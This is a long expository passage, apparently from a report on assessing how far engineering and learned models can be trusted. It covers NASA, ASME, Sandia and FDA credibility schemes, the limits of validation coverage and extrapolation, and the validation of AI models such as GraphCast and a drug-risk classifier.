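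The analyst first describes four things: the phantom test, the simulation of the phantom test, a patient in a scanner, and the simulation of that patient. Measurements connect the first two. Nothing connects the simulated patient directly to the real one, so the analyst lists how the two real settings differ:

| | Phantom test | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of the implant | Salt water in a container | Many kinds of tissue, in men and women of different ages and builds |
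| Path of the lead | Laid out by engineers | Depends on the patient's anatomy and the surgeon |
| Source of the radio waves | A radio-frequency coil by itself | A complete MRI scanner |

The analyst then lists what the two simulations have in common and what changes between them. Both use Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, the same heat equations, and the same electrical properties for the device. The analyst checks whether each shared part still suits the patient, given each difference in the table. Maxwell's equations hold in both tissue and salt water, so they are easy to assess. The heat equations need more thought, because blood carries heat away and the phantom has no circulation. Leaving out blood flow would probably overstate the temperature, which the company might accept when it is looking for the worst case.

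The patient simulation replaces the salt water with a virtual human body and moves the lead, and the analyst next has to explain why the predictions deserve trust after each change. Moving the lead is probably harder to justify, because the lead's length and path strongly affect how much current reaches the tip. The company could repeat the phantom test with several lead paths. If the model predicted the heating for each path without retuning, the company would have measurements as well as an argument to support this step. Pathmanathan and colleagues intend the method for planning validation as well as for judging it.

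The analyst also has to justify any difference between the output that was tested and the one the decision depends on. The probes measure the temperature at a few points in salt water, but the decision depends on the temperature at the hottest point in living tissue. Other evidence can help, such as animal experiments that used an earlier version of the device but included blood flow. The last step is an overall judgement, which remains subjective.

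The method breaks the question of whether a box of salt water is enough like a person into about a dozen smaller questions, so a reviewer can dispute each answer separately. Its weakness is that a difference nobody thinks of is left out of the table, and nobody has to defend it.

### Why coverage shrinks as inputs multiply

For one input, it is easy to see how much of the range the tests cover. For many inputs it becomes deceptive. If the tests cover a share c of the range of each of n independent inputs, in every combination, they cover this share of the combined range:

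coverage = cⁿ

Ground temperature is only one of the conditions that vary for the rover. Dust settles on the radiator, the slope changes how much sky the rover faces, and the battery ages. If tests cover 80 per cent of the range of each input, they cover 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the combinations of three inputs, and about 1 per cent of the combinations of 20.

| Independent inputs | Combined range covered, at 80% of each | Share of each input needed to cover 80% of the combined range | Tests needed to try five values of each input in every combination |
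|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 5 |
| 3 | 51% | 92.8% | 125 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | about 9.8 million |
| 20 | 1% | 98.9% | about 95 trillion |

On average, a use picked at random from the 20-input range would have four inputs outside their tested ranges, and hardly any use would have all 20 inside.

These figures still overstate the coverage of most test programmes, because they apply only if engineers tested the inputs in combination. Engineers often change one input at a time and hold the others at typical values. With three inputs, the smallest convex region containing those test points is an octahedron, which fills only a sixth of the box formed by the tested ranges. Coverage then drops from 51 per cent to about 9 per cent.

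The 1 per cent figure can make the tests look less useful than they are. Inputs are often related, and two that always rise and fall together count as one. Real uses also tend to cluster around typical conditions. Most importantly, many inputs barely affect the answer. If only three of the 20 matter, the tests cover about 51 per cent of the combined range of those three, and the engineers can concentrate further tests on them.

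The engineers usually find out which inputs matter by varying them in the model and watching the output. If the modellers wrongly left out the effect of dust on the radiator, this sensitivity analysis will show that dust has no effect, and the engineers will see no reason to test it. They therefore need some measurements, or knowledge of similar systems, to check the sensitivities. The calculation also requires them to list the inputs and state their ranges, which is feasible for a rover but not for something as open-ended as an arbitrary plan of action.

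### What can justify going further

Tests can seldom cover every condition, so trusting a prediction outside the tested conditions requires a reason to expect that the model will still be accurate there.

The best reason to trust a model beyond its tested conditions is usually a well-established physical law. The rover loses heat to the ground mainly by radiation, and a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the rover's underside is at −100 °C and both surfaces radiate almost perfectly, the underside gives off about 51 watts per square metre. Ground at −170 °C radiates back about 6.4 watts, and ground at −190 °C about 2.7. The net loss therefore rises from about 45 to 48 watts, or roughly 8 per cent. The law has held over a far wider range of temperatures than this, so the engineers have a decent argument that the last 20 degrees will change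 the heat loss little. A model fitted only to data has no such law to support it outside the range of that data.

But a model contains more than the law. It also contains simplifications, and these may hold only in the tested range. In the handbook, NASA gives the example of simulations that treat air as a perfect gas. The approximation works well for many flows below the speed of sound and somewhat above it. For air, it gives this temperature where the flow comes to rest against a vehicle:

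T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 M²)

T is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the vehicle's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. With air at 250 kelvin, the formula gives 450 kelvin at Mach 2, which is about right. At Mach 25, during entry from orbit, it gives about 31,500 kelvin. The real air is several times cooler because its molecules vibrate strongly and break apart, which absorbs much of the energy. Experiments at Mach 2 would not reveal the problem, because the molecules stay intact at that speed, so more data from the tested range would only make engineers more confident in a formula that fails at Mach 25. NASA advises restricting such a model to the lower speeds and recording why.

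Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately and then build up to the whole. NASA recommends testing models at low levels of assembly while engineers build and test the corresponding hardware, so that the team can settle one part before adding the next. This makes it easier to cover the possible inputs. Testing every combination of five values for each of 20 inputs takes about 95 trillion tests, but if the system consists of ten parts with two inputs each, testing every combination within each part takes 250. A company can also use tests of the parts to predict the behaviour of a whole system that it cannot test.

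Validating a model's parts in place of the whole depends on knowing how the parts interact. *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Pathmanathan and Gray, 2018) makes this point about heart models. Modellers start from ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a heart cell, and combine the channels into a cell and the cells into a heart. Most cell models assume that the currents through the channels are independent and can be added up. If modellers validate only the channels, their trust in the simulated heart rests on those tests and on the theory of how the parts combine. Pathmanathan and Gray warn that living systems show emergent behaviour, which nobody can predict from the parts alone, so tests of the whole may be especially important.

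The parts of a model may also be less well tested than people assume. Pathmanathan and Gray report that modellers do not commonly validate a new ion-channel model by itself, and that simulating the experiments behind a model does not always reproduce the original data. Beattie and colleagues, whose work they cite, tested a model of one potassium current more thoroughly. They calibrated it with eight seconds of recordings from a cell, then tested it against five minutes of different recordings from the same cell.

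A third kind of support is agreement at intermediate scales, between the small tests and the full-sized use. A heart model might match measurements on single cells, then on a strip of tissue, before anyone relies on it for the whole organ. For the shuttle's tiles, a few shots with foam blocks of 30 and then 300 cubic inches would have shown whether Crater's predictions still held for larger debris. Each success without retuning makes it less likely that the model works at only one scale.

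Engineers have to look at the trend in the errors as well as whether each test passes. Suppose a model is wrong by 2 per cent in a one-tenth-scale test, 4 per cent at one-fifth scale and 8 per cent at two-fifths. If the project allows 10 per cent, the model passes all three tests, but its error is growing in proportion to size and would reach 20 per cent at full scale. A steady error of 8 per cent would have been a better sign. Agreement can also be misleading if the measurement is too coarse. Pathmanathan and Gray note that validating a global output, such as the electrical trace a doctor records from the skin, gives only indirect evidence about activity at particular places in the heart. Large local errors could cancel in the total.

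Intermediate tests also cannot reveal a mechanism that starts beyond the range they cover. On the rover, metal and plastic shrink by different amounts as they cool, so a joint that stays tight at −170 °C could open at −185 °C and change the path by which heat escapes. The radiation law would still hold, and every component might have passed its own test, but the model would wrongly treat the joint as tight. Engineers who suspected the joint could search published data on each material for changes between −170 and −190 °C and cool a sample joint in a small chamber, but they would have no reason to do either if nobody suspected it.

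## Do the grades show whether a prediction is right?

The rover's thermal model got level 2 for validation. The manager can tell from this grade that the model matched chamber tests on a similar rover, but not how closely. A model that was wrong by a tenth of a degree would get the same grade as one that barely met the project's criterion. Critics of graded credibility object to this kind of gap, to how people use the grades, and to the effort of producing them.

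### Careful work and small errors

Barna Szabó, an engineer at the software firm ESRD, argues that NASA and ASME ask for credibility when decision makers need reliability. He defines credibility as evidence that a team did suitable verification, validation and uncertainty analysis, and reliability as the accuracy of predictions for the quantities that the decision depends on. He says a team could comply fully with the standards and still have no figure for the error in its predictions. In *Simulation governance* (2011), Szabó and Actis had already called for new technical requirements for engineering software. His firm has a commercial interest in such requirements, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

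One of his examples is a spacecraft for which engineers must report every margin of safety to within 3 per cent. A part's margin of safety is its strength divided by the calculated stress, minus one. To estimate the numerical error, engineers can solve the same problem on finer and finer meshes and estimate the value that the answers are approaching. Suppose the highest stress in a bracket comes out as 92, then 98, then 100 megapascals. The first increase is 6 and the second is 2, a third as large. If each later increase is also a third of the one before, the remaining increases will add up to 1 and the stress will settle at 101 megapascals.

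The stress from the finest mesh is therefore about 1 per cent too low. If the bracket can bear 110 megapascals, the margin is 110/100 − 1 = 0.100 on the finest mesh and 110/101 − 1 = 0.089 at the limit of mesh refinement. The reported margin is about 12 per cent too high, four times the tolerance. A project that had set its numerical requirement for the stress instead of the margin could give this model a good verification grade.

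Szabó also points out that the method works only if the exact answer is finite. In the standard theory of elastic solids, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite, so the computed stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer and never settles. A team could refine its mesh carefully and document every step, and still have no valid stress value to report for that corner.

Szabó overstates the case when he describes NASA's grades as measures of process, since from level 2 upwards the verification and validation grades also depend on how large the errors are and whether the results match a referent. But he is right that a manager can receive a fully compliant report without an error figure, because NASA accepts reports that have no numerical uncertainty.

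### Sandia's maturity model

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, has its own graded scheme, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. It isn't a model of anything physical. Assessors use it to grade a simulation effort on six elements, with four levels for each. The 2007 version looks like this in outline:

| Element | Question for the assessor | Level 0 | Level 3 |
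|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | What has the team simplified or left out? | Little detail, chosen for convenience | Almost nothing simplified, down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | How much of the model is physics, and how much is tuning? | Unknown or purely fitted equations | Physics throughout, with minimal tuning |
| Code verification | Do software faults distort the results? | Minimal testing | Rigorous benchmark tests of everything important |
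| Solution verification | Do numerical or human errors distort the results? | Unknown or large effect | Small effect on all important outputs, which other analysts have reproduced |
| Validation | How carefully has the team compared the model with experiments? | Few comparisons, if any | Comparisons for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | How thoroughly has the team studied them? | Not studied | Comprehensive study of inputs and of the model itself |

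Sandia National Laboratories (2007) had already acknowledged Szabó's point, stating in its summary that the maturity model does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application. The designers nevertheless found that users commonly took a higher score to mean a more accurate simulation. In their counterexample, a team starts to account for variation in the strength of welded joints, and its score for uncertainty rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows how much they could vary with the welds.

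Defenders of the grades usually say they help people talk about evidence. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, call the scheme a communication tool that has to come with a discussion of the supporting evidence. On this view, a manager who sees a 0 for solution verification should ask why, and the answer matters more than the 0. That defence is reasonable when grades come with their evidence, but it doesn't apply when a manager sees only the chart.

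Models with higher grades probably tend to predict better, since a team that looks for errors will find some. But a fine mesh is a common sign of careful work, and in the blind study of the FDA's benchmark blood pump, the number of cells in a simulation did not correlate strongly with its error. Another blind study could test the link between grades and accuracy if assessors graded every submission before anyone saw the measurements, then checked whether higher grades went with smaller errors.

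### Calculating the error at a tested point

ASME has a numerical alternative in V&V 20, its 2009 standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. Engineers first subtract the measured value D from the simulated value S to get the comparison error:

E = S − D

Several errors contribute to E. The simulation may be wrong because the model's equations are wrong (δ_model), because the computer solved them imprecisely (δ_num) or because the inputs were off (δ_input). The measurement has its own error (δ_D). So:

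E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The engineers want δ_model. They don't know the other three errors, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be, as a standard uncertainty (u). If the three are independent, they will rarely all push the same way, so engineers combine them by adding their squares:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Suppose the simulation gives 105 and the experiment 100, and the numerical, input and data uncertainties are 2, 3 and 4. Then the difference, E, is 5, and the combined uncertainty, u_val, is √(4 + 9 + 16) = √29, or about 5.4. The model's own error is therefore roughly 5 ± 5.4, or −0.4 to 10.4. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the model's true error. A range with a 95 per cent chance would be about twice as wide, from −6 to 16.

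An E smaller than its uncertainty doesn't mean the model has passed. The model could be almost perfect or 10 too high, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. If a better instrument cut the data uncertainty from 4 to 1, u_val would fall to 3.7, and the same difference of 5 would start to look like a real fault in the model.

The calculation also helps the engineers decide what to improve. Eliminating the numerical error would lower u_val only from 5.4 to 5.0, while halving the measurement uncertainty would lower it to 4.1. Grades might show that both verification and the test data need work, but not which improvement would reduce u_val more.

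All of this holds only for one output at the point where the engineers have a measurement. Suppose the 105 is a temperature at a tested flow speed, and the decision concerns a higher speed, where the simulation gives 140. The engineers can recalculate the numerical and input uncertainties at the new speed, which takes only the model. But they have no measurement D there, so they can't calculate E. If the uncertainties are still 2 and 3 and the engineers report 140 ± 3.6, they have left out the model's own error, which was probably about 5 at the tested speed and may be larger at the new one. To assume the error is still about 5, they need the same kind of justification as for any other use of the model beyond the tested conditions.

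Calibration can make E misleading even at the tested points. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) includes the example of a simple machine that would turn an input x into an output of 0.65x if it had no losses. The real machine has losses that grow with x, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + cx). The modellers leave the losses out, then tune the efficiency to fit the data. The table shows what happens with c = 1/20, the value Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used in 2014, if the modellers tune by least squares to perfect measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4:

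| Input x | Real output | Error of 0.65x | Error after tuning (0.56x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | +5% | −10% |
| 2 | 1.18 | +10% | −6% |
| 3 | 1.70 | +15% | −1% |
| 4 | 2.17 | +20% | +3% |
| 8 (not tested) | 3.71 | +40% | +20% |

Tuning halves the worst error in the tested range, from 20 to 10 per cent, by setting the efficiency to 0.56 instead of the correct 0.65 to compensate for the missing losses. This compensation fails beyond the tested range, and at x = 8 the tuned model's prediction is 20 per cent too high. A test that ignores the model's having been tuned to the same data does not account for this.

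The tuned machine is also too low at one end of its range and too high at the other, and averaging over the whole range could hide this. Statisticians can test each part of the range separately, as *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* does, but more tests raise the chance of a false alarm. With three independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. A standard correction divides the 5 per cent among the three tests.

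The grades are still useful alongside an error estimate such as 5 ± 5.4. If the analysts forget an uncertain input, u_val comes out too small, and nothing in the calculation shows the mistake. An independent reviewer, or an assessor grading input pedigree, might notice it. So a decision maker needs the error estimate, where there is one, and some account of how far to trust it.

### Averaging the grades

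The levels from 0 to 4 only rank the evidence, and the steps between them aren't equal, so averaging them can be misleading. Moving from level 1 to level 2 might take an afternoon, while reaching level 4 might require a flight to the Moon.

An average of the levels would depend partly on how they are labeled, and NASA allows projects to change the labels to suit their needs. Suppose model A has level 4 for one factor and level 1 for another, and model B has level 2 for both. A's average is 2.5 and B's is 2. If the five levels, 0 to 4, are relabeled 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7, they stay in the same order, but A's average becomes 4 and B's becomes 5. B now has the higher average, although neither model has changed.

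Averaging also lets strong factors hide weak ones. The rover's eleven grades average 2.5, and its thresholds average 2.7. If the team improved its paperwork until both management factors reached level 4, the average would rise to 2.8 and pass, even though validation stayed at level 2. NASA advises against comparing grades across factors as well as combining them, so a 3 for verification and a 2 for validation don't mean that the team did verification better.

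NASA offers radar plots as one way to present the grades, but these can lead readers to average the grades by eye. Readers tend to judge such a plot by the area of its shape, which depends on the order of the spokes. With four spokes, grades of 4, 4, 1 and 1 enclose over 50 per cent more area than the same grades in the order 4, 1, 4 and 1. A bar chart with the thresholds marked avoids this.

Sandia's designers also warned against a single score. They compared averaging the six element scores to calculating a chain's breaking strength by averaging the strengths of its links. They expected managers to want a single score anyway, so they recommended always reporting the lowest, average and highest scores together. In their example, four subsystems have 24 scores in total, with a minimum of 0.0, an average of 1.1 and a maximum of 2.0. A reader who sees the 0.0 is at least prompted to ask which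 part it belongs to.

Sandia's designers did use some arithmetic themselves, since they allowed scores such as 1.5 for a team that had done half of what level 2 requires. NASA gives no partial credit. Sandia's designers also related the elements to each other in a more defensible way, by capping the scores for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. A model that scored 0 for solution verification could not score 3 for validation, however many experiments it matched, because the agreement might come from numerical errors that happened to cancel.

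### Who sets the levels, and would anyone else agree?

NASA projects choose their own thresholds, companies using V&V 40 write their own levels, and the FDA's guidance sets no required level. A critic might object that projects and companies can decide both how their models are graded and what grade is good enough.

Sandia's experience suggests that a universal pass mark would cause problems too. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, found that people at the laboratory had come to treat level 2 as necessary for nuclear weapons work, though no rule required it. They thought this was wrong because simulations below level 2 often gave decision makers very useful information. The belief probably arose partly because the table's column headings linked level 2 to high-consequence decisions. The team deleted those headings,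 along with the word "maturity", which people had interpreted as a grade.

Setting thresholds early keeps a project from fitting them to its grades. Sandia's designers worried that assessors who know which levels a project requires will be inclined to award them. They wanted assessors to grade with little or no regard to the requirements, which the project would then set using the same level descriptions. A project could guard against both problems by writing its thresholds down early and having people who have not seen them do the grading. That is easier with outside assessors than in a small team like the rover's.

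Even with fixed levels and honestly set thresholds, two assessors might grade the same evidence differently. Hills and colleagues reviewed the maturity model in its third version and still found significant differences in how teams approached an assessment and read the descriptions, some of which were vague even to specialists. In some cases one analyst quickly filled in the table alone, while in others analysts, developers and experimentalists met several times to agree on the scores.

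The review team rewrote the descriptions and added notes on what separates each level from the one below. It specified that every assessment team should include an analyst, a software developer, an experimentalist, the customer and a specialist in the scheme, and it gave the specialists nine hours of formal training. Four teams then tried the new version on Sandia projects, including a neutron tube and the vibration of a bomb carried under an aircraft. They saw value in the process, but reported that reaching consensus was hard and took many compromises. One complaint was that the scheme was "too complicated, too subjective", and the uncertainty element gave the teams the most trouble.

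These trials show that people find the grading hard, but not how often they disagree, because each team graded a different simulation. To measure agreement, Sandia would have to give the same evidence to two trained teams that don't confer, then allow for the agreement expected by chance. If each team gives level 2 to ten of 20 items and level 3 to the other ten, they will agree on about ten by chance. Agreement on 15 items would be 75 per cent, but only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

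Hills and colleagues made disagreement easier to see. Under the revised procedure, team members grade the model separately before they meet, and if they can't agree, the chart shows the lowest, middle and highest levels they gave. A manager learns more from seeing that validation grades ranged from 1 to 3 than from seeing a negotiated 2. NASA's independent reviewers regrade the factors only at level 4 of its review factors, so most of its projects could adopt this idea with little extra work.

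### What an assessment costs

Grading a model takes work separate from producing the evidence. Sandia's four trial teams had between six and eleven members and met two or three times, so the meetings took a few days of staff time at most, plus preparation. Scheduling was difficult, and some of the people whose input mattered most were reluctant to come. The review team also recorded very different opinions of earlier assessments. Some analysts had learned a lot, while one said "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me".

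The complaint is partly justified. Hills and colleagues concluded that the main effect of past assessments had been better communication within the assessment team. The assessments had taught customers more about a simulation's credibility, or led managers to change a programme, in only a limited number of areas. Even a few days' work is hard to justify if the result changes no decision. The new procedure therefore begins with preliminary checks. Before it spends money on a full assessment, the team has to understand what the customer needs, for instance, and have some evidence that the simulation resembles reality. Participants also asked for a lighter version for small projects.

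Evidence usually costs far more than meetings, and the cost rises steeply towards the upper levels. The schemes therefore call for less evidence when less is at stake. Pilch (2006), who worked on Sandia's scheme, suggested matching the rigour to the customer's tolerance for risk, across uses ranging from early studies to decisions based on the simulation. Alternatively, Pilch suggested, the analysts could tell the customer what risk comes with the rigour that the budget allows.

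Craven (2022), in *Commenters seek improvements in FDA's computational modeling draft guidance*, reports that industry groups generally praised the risk-based approach in the FDA's draft guidance. The changes they requested suggest that cost was not their main concern. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, wanted guidance on submissions that combine several models. Two groups of drug modellers doubted that the framework would suit their models, which describe some biological pathways only in outline, and asked for separate guidance. SIMCor, a research consortium, wanted a category for real-world data.

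The lack of comments about cost is weak evidence that the burden is acceptable. The commenters Craven describes are a trade association, specialist modelling groups and research consortia, all of which have reasons to want regulators to accept simulations. A small company that found the evidence too expensive might run the physical test instead and would have had little reason to write to the FDA.

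## Can the schemes grade models learned from data?

Most of the models discussed so far rest on equations that people wrote. Some also contain fitted numbers, like the 0.0195 in Crater, but an engineer can read the equation and ask whether it makes sense for a bigger piece of foam. A learned model, such as a neural network, consists almost entirely of fitted numbers, often millions of them. A training program adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples, and nobody writes down a law that connects the inputs to the outputs.

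An assessor grading a model learned from data can examine only the data, the network and its results, because there is no equation to question. The schemes' method of rating risk applies to learned models almost unchanged, but there is much less agreement on what should count as evidence for such models.

### Which learned models the rules cover

The FDA's 2023 guidance for medical devices covers only physics-based models and the physics-based parts of hybrid models. The FDA's slides list two kinds of hybrid: a physics-based model with a learned component, and a learned model trained on the output of a physics-based one.

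Suppose the stent company calculated strain with ordinary mechanics but used a neural network, fitted to laboratory samples, to describe how the metal stretches. The guidance would cover the mechanics but not the network, although an error in either would change the predicted strain. Tests on whole stents would catch some of the network's errors, because they compare the model's combined prediction with measurements, but they would not show how the network behaves at strains the tests never reached.

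V&V 40 is also a standard for physics-based models. ASME has a separate subcommittee, VVUQ 70, for machine learning in engineering models.

For devices that use generative AI, the FDA is considering a different approach from credibility factors. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 in which it doubts that exhaustive testing of such devices would be practical. It suggests assessing them somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with benchmark tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication, followed by confirmation in realistic clinical conditions. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper requests comments by 19 October 2026 and sets no rules.

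In its 2026 handbook, NASA says that its standard should suit most cases in which an AI model predicts how a real system will respond. It considers the standard less applicable to chatbots, image generators and note-taking software, except for notes whose details matter, such as those from a validation test. A team that uses AI only to process a simulation's output, for example to sort the results into clusters, should still ask how this affects credibility.

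### What NASA asks of a learned model

NASA's advice on AI is short and consists of recommendations. Suppose the rover's engineers replaced their thermal model with a neural network trained on the chamber tests. The table shows what each recommendation would protect them from:

| NASA's recommendation | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Validate against data independent of the training data | The network reproduces the twelve nights in its training data and fails on a thirteenth |
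| Have enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence that the use needs | Many different networks fit the twelve nights equally well and disagree about the Moon |
| Include off-nominal conditions in the data | No training night had a failed heater, so the network predicts a normal temperature when one fails |
| Look for coincidental patterns | The engineers always ran the coldest tests with a full battery, so the network treats a full battery as a sign of cold ground |
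| Check that the data are not "too clean" | The engineers smoothed the sensor readings before training, and noisy readings on the Moon throw the network off |
| Choose a suitable size of network | A small network misses the effect of dust, and an oversized one fits accidents in the data |

The recommendation on parameters is hard to follow literally. Swapping two units in the same layer of an ordinary neural network, together with their connections, doesn't change any output, so no amount of data can determine the value of each parameter. A team can show only that the network's predictions are stable, for instance by training it several times from different random starting values and comparing the predictions.

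The check for coincidental patterns is more useful, but someone has to suspect the pattern first. The rover's engineers could find the link between cold and a full battery by running one cold night with a half-empty battery, if they thought to try it.

NASA also concedes that evaluating some AI models may be difficult or impossible. With a closed commercial model, the team may be unable to examine either the model or its training data. Developers of "open" models often publish the network's parameters but not the training data. NASA compares such models to commercial engineering packages, which are also largely black boxes.

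Undisclosed training data can lower a model's validation grade as well as its data pedigree grade. If a team doesn't know what data went into a model, it can't show that its validation data are independent, because the developer may have trained the model on the same published measurements. The team could instead use unpublished measurements or make new ones after the model is finished. The model could then earn a respectable validation grade while its data pedigree grade stayed at 0, and the decision maker would see both.

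### The FDA's draft for drugs

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery. The FDA proposes seven steps, a shorter version of the nine steps in its device guidance. The first three, which run from defining the question of interest to assessing the model risk, again come from V&V 40. In step 4 the company plans how to establish the model's credibility. It carries out the plan in step 5, documents the results and any departures from the plan in step 6, and decides in step 7 whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

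The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an invented Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the results showed that some people were at low risk. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify those people from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so they can go home. The question of interest is which participants are at low risk and don't need monitoring in hospital. The model's output will be the only evidence used in the decision, so the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a person wrongly classified as low risk could have the reaction where nobody can treat it. The model risk is therefore high.

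The FDA stops the example there, but it is worth taking a step further. The company has records from earlier trials in which doctors watched everyone, so it could train the model on some trials and keep one back for testing. Suppose the model labels 300 people in that trial as low-risk, and none of them had the reaction. That doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true rate among such people were p, the chance of seeing no reactions among n of them would be:

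(1 − p)ⁿ

If the reaction rate among low-risk people were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no reactions in 300 of them would be about 5 per cent. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of all participants have the reaction, the company has shown that the model can find a safer group, but that group's rate may be only half the overall rate. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 low-risk people with no reactions.

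In step 7, the FDA lists what a company can do if the evidence falls short. The company can collect more data or test the model more rigorously, add other controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the context of use. It can also reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. For example, Drug A's maker could require a doctor to examine each low-risk person before discharge. The FDA then recommends testing how well the doctor and the model perform together, since a doctor who nearly always agrees with the model adds little.

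For step 4, instead of using V&V 40's factors and gradations, the FDA lists what the company should describe: the model's inputs and structure, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, how the company trained and tested the model, and what limitations remain. The level of detail depends on the risk. The FDA says the criteria for acceptable performance should be stricter for high-risk models, but sets no figures.

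The FDA also avoids the confusing term "validation data", which machine-learning engineers often use for the data that help them choose between versions of a network during development. The FDA calls these *tuning data* and counts them as part of development. Its *test data* are used only after training and should be independent of all the data used before, for instance because they come from a different trial or health system. Good agreement with tuning data is closer to calibration than to validation, for the same reason as with Crater's small test pieces.

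A model's performance can also drop after the assessment if new inputs differ from its training data, which the FDA calls *data drift*, and some models keep adapting in use. The FDA therefore recommends monitoring a model for as long as a manufacturer relies on it, with planned triggers for testing it again.

The draft is still pending, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued in January 2026, including a clear context of use and a risk-based assessment of performance. Following an executive order, the FDA (2026) has begun to write "super intelligence" where its older documents say "artificial intelligence", so a final version of the draft may have a different title.

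### A common framework for drug models

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, endorsed a broader framework called M15 in January 2026. The FDA adopted it in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). M15 is final but not binding. It applies to all models that companies use to draw conclusions about a drug from trials, laboratory work and earlier knowledge, and it lists machine learning as one of the methods.

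M15 also adapts V&V 40's steps from the question of interest to model risk. The developer then rates *model impact*, how far its approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A company that used a neural network in place of a standard study might rate the impact as high even if a wrong answer would do little harm.

The two documents can lead to different risk ratings for the same model. In another of the FDA's invented examples, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The consequence is high and the influence is low, and the FDA rates the risk as medium. Under M15, the higher of the two ratings may determine the risk, so a reviewer could justify a high risk rating for a model with the same profile.

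M15 calls for verification, validation and an assessment of applicability when evaluating models, but leaves the technical details to each field's accepted standards. It says developers of machine-learning models should consider overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training data, but sets no limit on how much is acceptable. It encourages validation against independent data and says this can be essential. Accepted practice can fill such gaps for long-established methods, but for learned models it is newer and differs between fields.

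### Learned weather forecasts

People have probably tested learned models most thoroughly in weather forecasting, because meteorologists can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. Conventional forecasting models solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, instead takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. It repeats this step, using its own predictions as input, until the forecast reaches ten days.

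In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later weather. They compared it with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on about 90 per cent of them, and on 99.7 per cent of those in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where nearly all weather occurs. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip.

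Testing GraphCast on years later than its training data gives a fairer estimate of its forecast error. If the team had picked test times at random, the model might have been trained on the weather at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and tested on noon of the same day, which would have made its error look smaller than it would be in a real forecast.

These scores are strong evidence, but they favour forecasts that average over the possible outcomes. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, with winds of 100 kilometres an hour in the town it hits and calm in the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. A forecast of 50 for both towns always has a squared error of 2,500, so it scores better even though neither town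 will have winds of 50.

### Data pedigree and verification

Data pedigree concerns some of the inputs to a physics-based model, such as the conductivity of the rover's insulation, but nearly everything in a learned model. GraphCast's training data, ERA5, are public and well documented, so an assessor could trace them. ECMWF produces ERA5 by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with observations, so GraphCast learned partly from another model. NASA warns that a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the model it is based on, plus its own. ERA5, for example, divides the globe into squares roughly 30 kilometres across, which is too coarse for the core of an intense cyclone. It therefore tends to underestimate the strongest winds, and a network that copied it perfectly would do the same.

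GraphCast was trained on 39 years of data at four snapshots a day, or about 57,000 snapshots with about 236 million values each. That is about 370,000 values for each of the network's 36.7 million parameters, but the values are far from independent. The air over Paris at noon is much like the air over Paris at six in the evening, or over a suburb at noon. For rare weather, the number of separate events matters more than the number of values. The strongest tropical cyclones occur only a few times a year, so the training data include at most a couple of hundred of them.

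Two of the main verification methods, comparing results with an exact solution and reducing mesh error, don't apply to a trained network because it doesn't solve stated equations. The team can still check the software that prepares the data and runs the network, which is the main thing M15 asks for under verification. These checks need care because training can hide mistakes. If someone enters some of the temperatures in Fahrenheit by mistake, training will fit the parameters to the wrong numbers, and the program will run without an error message.

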